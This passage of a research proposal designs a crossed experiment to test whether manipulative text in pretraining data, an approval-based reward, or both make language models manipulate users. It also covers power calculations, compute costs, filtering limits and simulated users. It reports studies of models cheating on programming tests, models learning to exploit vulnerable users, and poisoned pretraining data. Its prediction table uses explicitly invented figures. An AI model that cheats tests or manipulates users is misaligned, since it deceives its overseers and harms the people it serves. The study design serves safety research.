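Jose and Stastny (2026) came close to a crossed design in *Shallow Beliefs*, although they studied cheating on programming tasks rather than manipulation. They trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented this cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. They then gave this copy and the original model the same reinforcement learning, either on tasks where cheating earned the reward or on tasks with the loopholes closed.

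In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, with or without the documents. But the documents made the cheating models more misaligned in other situations. Misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. Jose and Stastny had hoped for the opposite, and they would not have predicted this result from questioning the model beforehand, because it endorsed the documents' view of cheating.

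Another set of documents, which described cheating AIs as judging ethical questions by their consequences, interacted clearly with the reward for cheating. Neither the documents nor the reward had much effect alone, but a model that received both judged ethical questions this way much more often. An experiment that varied only one of them would have missed the effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using fine-tuning instead of a reward. The same fine-tuning led to different values depending on which documents the model had read beforehand.

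Jose and Stastny's design still has gaps as a test of data against reward. Meta had already preference-tuned the starting model. The original model received no extra text, so it differed from the others in the amount of training as well as its content. They seem to have trained on each set of documents only once and repeated only the reinforcement learning.

Clay and colleagues crossed a model's starting rate with its reward, using a single competition math problem. The table gives the share of correct answers.

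| Starting model | No reward | All-or-nothing reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

The gap between the two models is 2.2 in log-odds without a reward. It grows to 4.0 with the all-or-nothing reward and becomes slightly negative with partial credit. Earlier training therefore seems to matter a lot under the all-or-nothing reward and little under partial credit, although both rewards favor the same answer. An experiment on manipulation should fix in advance how finely the reward grades responses.

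### The corpora and rewards

The proposed experiment pretrains a model on each of four corpora:

- ordinary text
- ordinary text with manipulation filtered out
- ordinary text with added depictions of manipulation
- ordinary text with added material on social skills and moral philosophy that contains no manipulation

All four corpora need the same number of tokens and text of similar quality. Each set of added documents could make up 1% of its corpus, the share Tice and colleagues used, and replace randomly chosen ordinary documents. The filtered corpus needs new documents of the same genre and length as those removed. These should be neutral, because replacing a deceitful salesman with an honest one would add a good example, and good examples had a large effect of their own in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

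The base models should also do about equally well on general tests, since a less capable model may manipulate less simply because it is worse at manipulating. The documents Tice and colleagues added lowered average scores on seven such tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Every model then goes through the same SFT. People should write the example responses, to keep out the earlier rewards that Yang and colleagues could not trace, and the responses must also pass the manipulation filter. Some runs could skip SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models and often matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. Conversation may be harder to learn without SFT.

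Each SFT model is then the starting point for four reward conditions:

- **None.** The researchers test the SFT model as it is.
- **Random.** They shuffle the approval scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of scores but breaks the link with what the model wrote.
- **Accuracy.** A response earns the reward if its factual answer is correct.
- **Approval.** Simulated users rate the responses, and some of them reward harmful encouragement, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

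The same prompts have to work for every reward, so each prompt needs a question with a checkable answer and a user who hopes for a particular answer. For example, a user who wants to stop taking a medicine could ask whether it is safe to stop suddenly. The answer the user hopes for should be correct in less than half of the prompts. Otherwise the accuracy reward could teach the model to agree with users, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

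The random reward needs an extra check because it can damage the model, and a low manipulation rate means little if the model can no longer hold a conversation. When Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, its general abilities collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics prompts instead, its score on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%, but its other abilities mostly survived.

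The same language model should simulate the users for all four corpora. If the laboratory trains a reward model on these users' ratings, it should train only one and use it for all four, so that any inherited biases are the same for every corpus.

### What to measure

The researchers record each SFT model's base rate of manipulation on each prompt before any reward training. Jose and Stastny's documents raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, so the final scores alone exaggerate how much the documents changed the effect of the reward.

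The main outcome is the change in log-odds because, in the simplest case of the formula from Shapira and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the base rate. A change that differs between corpora therefore points to an interaction between data and reward.

The researchers measure speed by counting how many scored responses a model needs before it manipulates in, say, 20% of conversations. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the documents made models learn to cheat sooner, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. The final cheating rates were close to 100% with or without the documents, so comparing only those rates would have missed the difference.

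**Targeting** is the difference in log-odds between conversations with exploitable users and those with everyone else. One test population should contain only 2% exploitable users, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy chats.

The tests should include situations that never occur in training, such as a sale, a negotiation and a summary of someone's email. One situation isn't enough, because Zaman and colleagues' model rankings agreed little between tasks.

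To separate ability from inclination, the researchers should also test each model with an explicit instruction to manipulate. People should judge a sample of conversations from every combination of corpus and reward, without knowing which combination produced each conversation.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The following percentages are invented to show the patterns. In the first two blocks, the main cause has a large effect and the other cause changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. In the third, the approval reward multiplies the odds by 1.5 with filtered text and by 50 otherwise.

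| Explanation | Corpus | None | Random | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content is the main cause | Filtered | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| | Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.3% |
| | Added manipulation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27.3% |
| | Added social skills | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.3% |
| The objective is the main cause | Filtered | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.5% |
| | Ordinary | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50.5% |
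| | Added manipulation | 3% | 3% | 3% | 60.5% |
| | Added social skills | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50.5% |
| The reward needs the content | Filtered | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | **2%** |
| | Ordinary | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50.5% |
| | Added manipulation | 3% | 3% | 3% | 60.5% |
| | Added social skills | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50.5% |

The second and third blocks differ in only one cell, filtered text with the approval reward. If the manipulation rate in that cell stays near 2%, manipulation requires both the filtered-out text and the approval reward. A laboratory that can't run the whole experiment should therefore start with the four combinations of ordinary or filtered text and accuracy or approval reward.

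The accuracy reward may reduce manipulation. A random reward may increase it by strengthening an existing habit, in which case the researchers should compare the approval reward with the random reward rather than with no reward. The social-skills corpus could also raise manipulation only when combined with the approval reward, which would mean that the corpus supplied a skill and the reward taught the model to misuse it.

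### How many runs does each cell need?

Results vary between training runs even when only chance differs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change in log-odds between such runs, and $\delta$ the size of the interaction. Testing for an interaction means comparing the reward's effect in two corpora, which involves four cells. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

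$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. Suppose that, compared with the accuracy reward, the approval reward multiplies the odds of manipulation by 9 with ordinary text and by 3 with filtered text. Then $\delta = \ln 3$, or 1.10, and $n$ is about $26\sigma^2$. This is a plausible size. The gap between Tice and colleagues' models with ordinary text and with good examples changed by about 0.5 during post-training, and the gap between Clay and colleagues' two models changed by 1.8 under the all-or-nothing reward.

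Published results imply very different values of $\sigma$. The ranges that Jose and Stastny report imply about 0.3, if we treat their scores as rates. In Nautiyal's experiment with a planted word, three runs with identical settings ended at 100%, 40% and 70%, which implies about 2.1.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per cell |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (from Jose and Stastny) | 3 |
| 0.6 (planning value) | 10 |
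| 2.1 (from Nautiyal) | 115 |

The lower estimate is probably too optimistic, because it averages ten measures of misalignment and leaves out variation from training on the documents. The higher estimate comes from three runs of a small model, each tested on only 20 prompts. The value of 0.6 is a guess between them and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot with several runs of one cell. Three runs per cell would be risky even if 0.3 were right. A permutation test measures how often randomly regrouping the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10 when comparing two cells with three runs each, but it can reach 0.03 with four runs each.

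Testing the same models more thoroughly doesn't replace training more of them. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) repeated a sycophancy test with different random choices of the wrong answer, and the model gave in between 75.75% and 79.5% of the time, a far smaller variation than between Nautiyal's training runs. Rare behavior still needs a large test. If a model manipulates in 2% of responses, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.23 in log-odds, and 5,000 would reduce it to 0.10.

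The repeated runs have to include pretraining. Ten reinforcement learning runs from one base model can't show that its corpus made the difference, because another model pretrained on the same text might behave differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across runs, apart from two outliers among the ten largest models. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Manipulation of a particular kind of user may therefore vary more between runs than a benchmark average does.

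### What it would cost

With ten runs per cell, the experiment needs 40 base models and 120 rounds of reward training, since the condition without a reward skips that training. At the size that Tice and colleagues used, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, each base model takes about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. Forty would take about 800,000 hours, which is more computing time than most academic groups can get.

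Smaller models make the experiment feasible. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. If computation grows with parameters times tokens, such a model needs about 260 hours. Forty of them need about 10,500 hours, roughly half as many as one of Tice and colleagues' models. Forty models with 4 billion parameters need about 42,000 hours. These totals exclude reward training and the simulated users.

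Adding text only near the end of pretraining would save more, and Tice and colleagues found that this gave most of the benefit of their good examples. This shortcut doesn't work for filtering, because the shared base model would already have learned from the manipulative text. Filtering also requires a public corpus. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 have one, but Tülu 3 builds on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data isn't public.

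It is less clear whether a model with 1 billion parameters can manipulate anyone. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Bansal and colleagues' model on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve. But holding a persuasive conversation is a different ability. If the model can't manipulate when told to, the experiment needs a larger model.

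### Can filtering ever remove enough?

No filter will find all the manipulation in a corpus, so a model trained on filtered text will still have seen some. If 1% of a 50-billion-token corpus is manipulative and the filter catches 90% of that, about 50 million manipulative tokens remain. Jose and Stastny needed only 59 million tokens of documents to link cheating with a style of ethical judgment. If the approval reward still produced manipulation after such filtering, the result would not show that manipulative text was unnecessary.

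The experiment would still be informative if manipulation fell. To learn more from a negative result, researchers could add a stricter filter that catches 99% of the targeted text, and have people read samples of what each filter left behind. If manipulation keeps falling as the remaining text shrinks, the result supports the content hypothesis. If manipulation doesn't change between the two filters, either the text matters little or a very small amount is enough.

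*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering pretraining data can durably keep knowledge relevant to biological threats out of a model, but similar filtering doesn't seem to protect against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Manipulation is probably closer to these, since it is more a way of behaving than a body of facts, so filtering may not prevent it either. This possibility is a reason to run the experiment, because a filter that demonstrably removed the text but left the behavior unchanged would be evidence against the content hypothesis.

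### Could a model assemble manipulation from innocent skills?

Removing complete examples of manipulation proves little about what the remaining text contributes if a reward can combine harmless skills into manipulation. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' puzzles, a reward combined rewriting steps. In mathematics, Clay and colleagues' unmodified model, when given partial credit, combined separate reasoning steps into solutions that differed from the one used to fine-tune the other model.

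A fifth corpus could test this directly by adding the social-skills material to the *filtered* text. Suppose a model trained on this corpus manipulates no more than the one trained on filtered text alone until it receives the approval reward, and then manipulates much more. The reward would have produced manipulation from skills that were harmless on their own. Neither hypothesis in its simple form describes that result, because the text contributed to the manipulation without containing any to imitate.

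For practical purposes, such a result would not settle the question in favor of the objective hypothesis, because a developer could prevent the behavior by changing the reward or, at least in part, by leaving out the added skills.

### Simulated users are not people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real participants. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. A simulated user that adds one point to every rating does no harm, because training depends on how responses to the same prompt compare. Generosity is a problem if it pushes ratings together at the top of the scale, because that shrinks the difference between the ratings of honest and manipulative replies.

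Other errors vary with the situation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents with simulated users and with people in the United States. The simulations underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Such errors could favor one corpus over another if the models trained on them steer conversations in different directions.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can suffer from confounding, as observational studies do. For instance, a warmer reply might lead the language model to play a lonelier user, so the experiment would change both the reply and the user. Giving each simulated user a detailed, fixed profile should reduce this problem, and researchers can check whether the user still fits the profile at the end of the conversation.

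How much these problems matter depends on the claim. To test whether a reward for approval can produce manipulation, researchers only need simulated users that reward manipulative replies. Estimating how often this would happen in a real product requires feedback from real people. Exposing vulnerable people to models trained to exploit them would be unethical, but volunteers could rate finished conversations, and researchers could compare these ratings with the simulated ones.

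### Would the result hold for large models?

Existing evidence conflicts on whether the influence of pretraining grows with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that when an attacker plants text in a pretraining corpus, the effect that remains after SFT is smaller in larger models. In the largest models, planted text had little or no effect if it lacked question-and-answer or speaker labels. Documents about AI likewise had little lasting effect on OpenAI's larger model in realistic tests. But Tice and colleagues cite work suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data.

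Bansal and colleagues found that increasing their model from 1 to 4 billion parameters made it better at competition mathematics before reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain from the reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's corpus increased that gain substantially. If the same pattern holds for manipulation, experiments on small models could detect an interaction between corpus and reward that persists at larger sizes, even if small models' base rates of manipulation don't match those of larger models.

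Repeating the four most informative cells at about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters would test whether the interaction changes with model size. With five pretraining runs per corpus, each on 50 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter models would take about 21,000 hours. Under the planning value of 0.6, five runs per cell could reliably detect only an interaction large enough to change the reward's multiplier by a factor of about five. If the interaction is similar in size across all three models, developers have some reason to expect it in a larger one. If it shrinks or reverses as the models grow, the small models still show what can happen, but developers can't use them to choose the text or reward for a much larger model.
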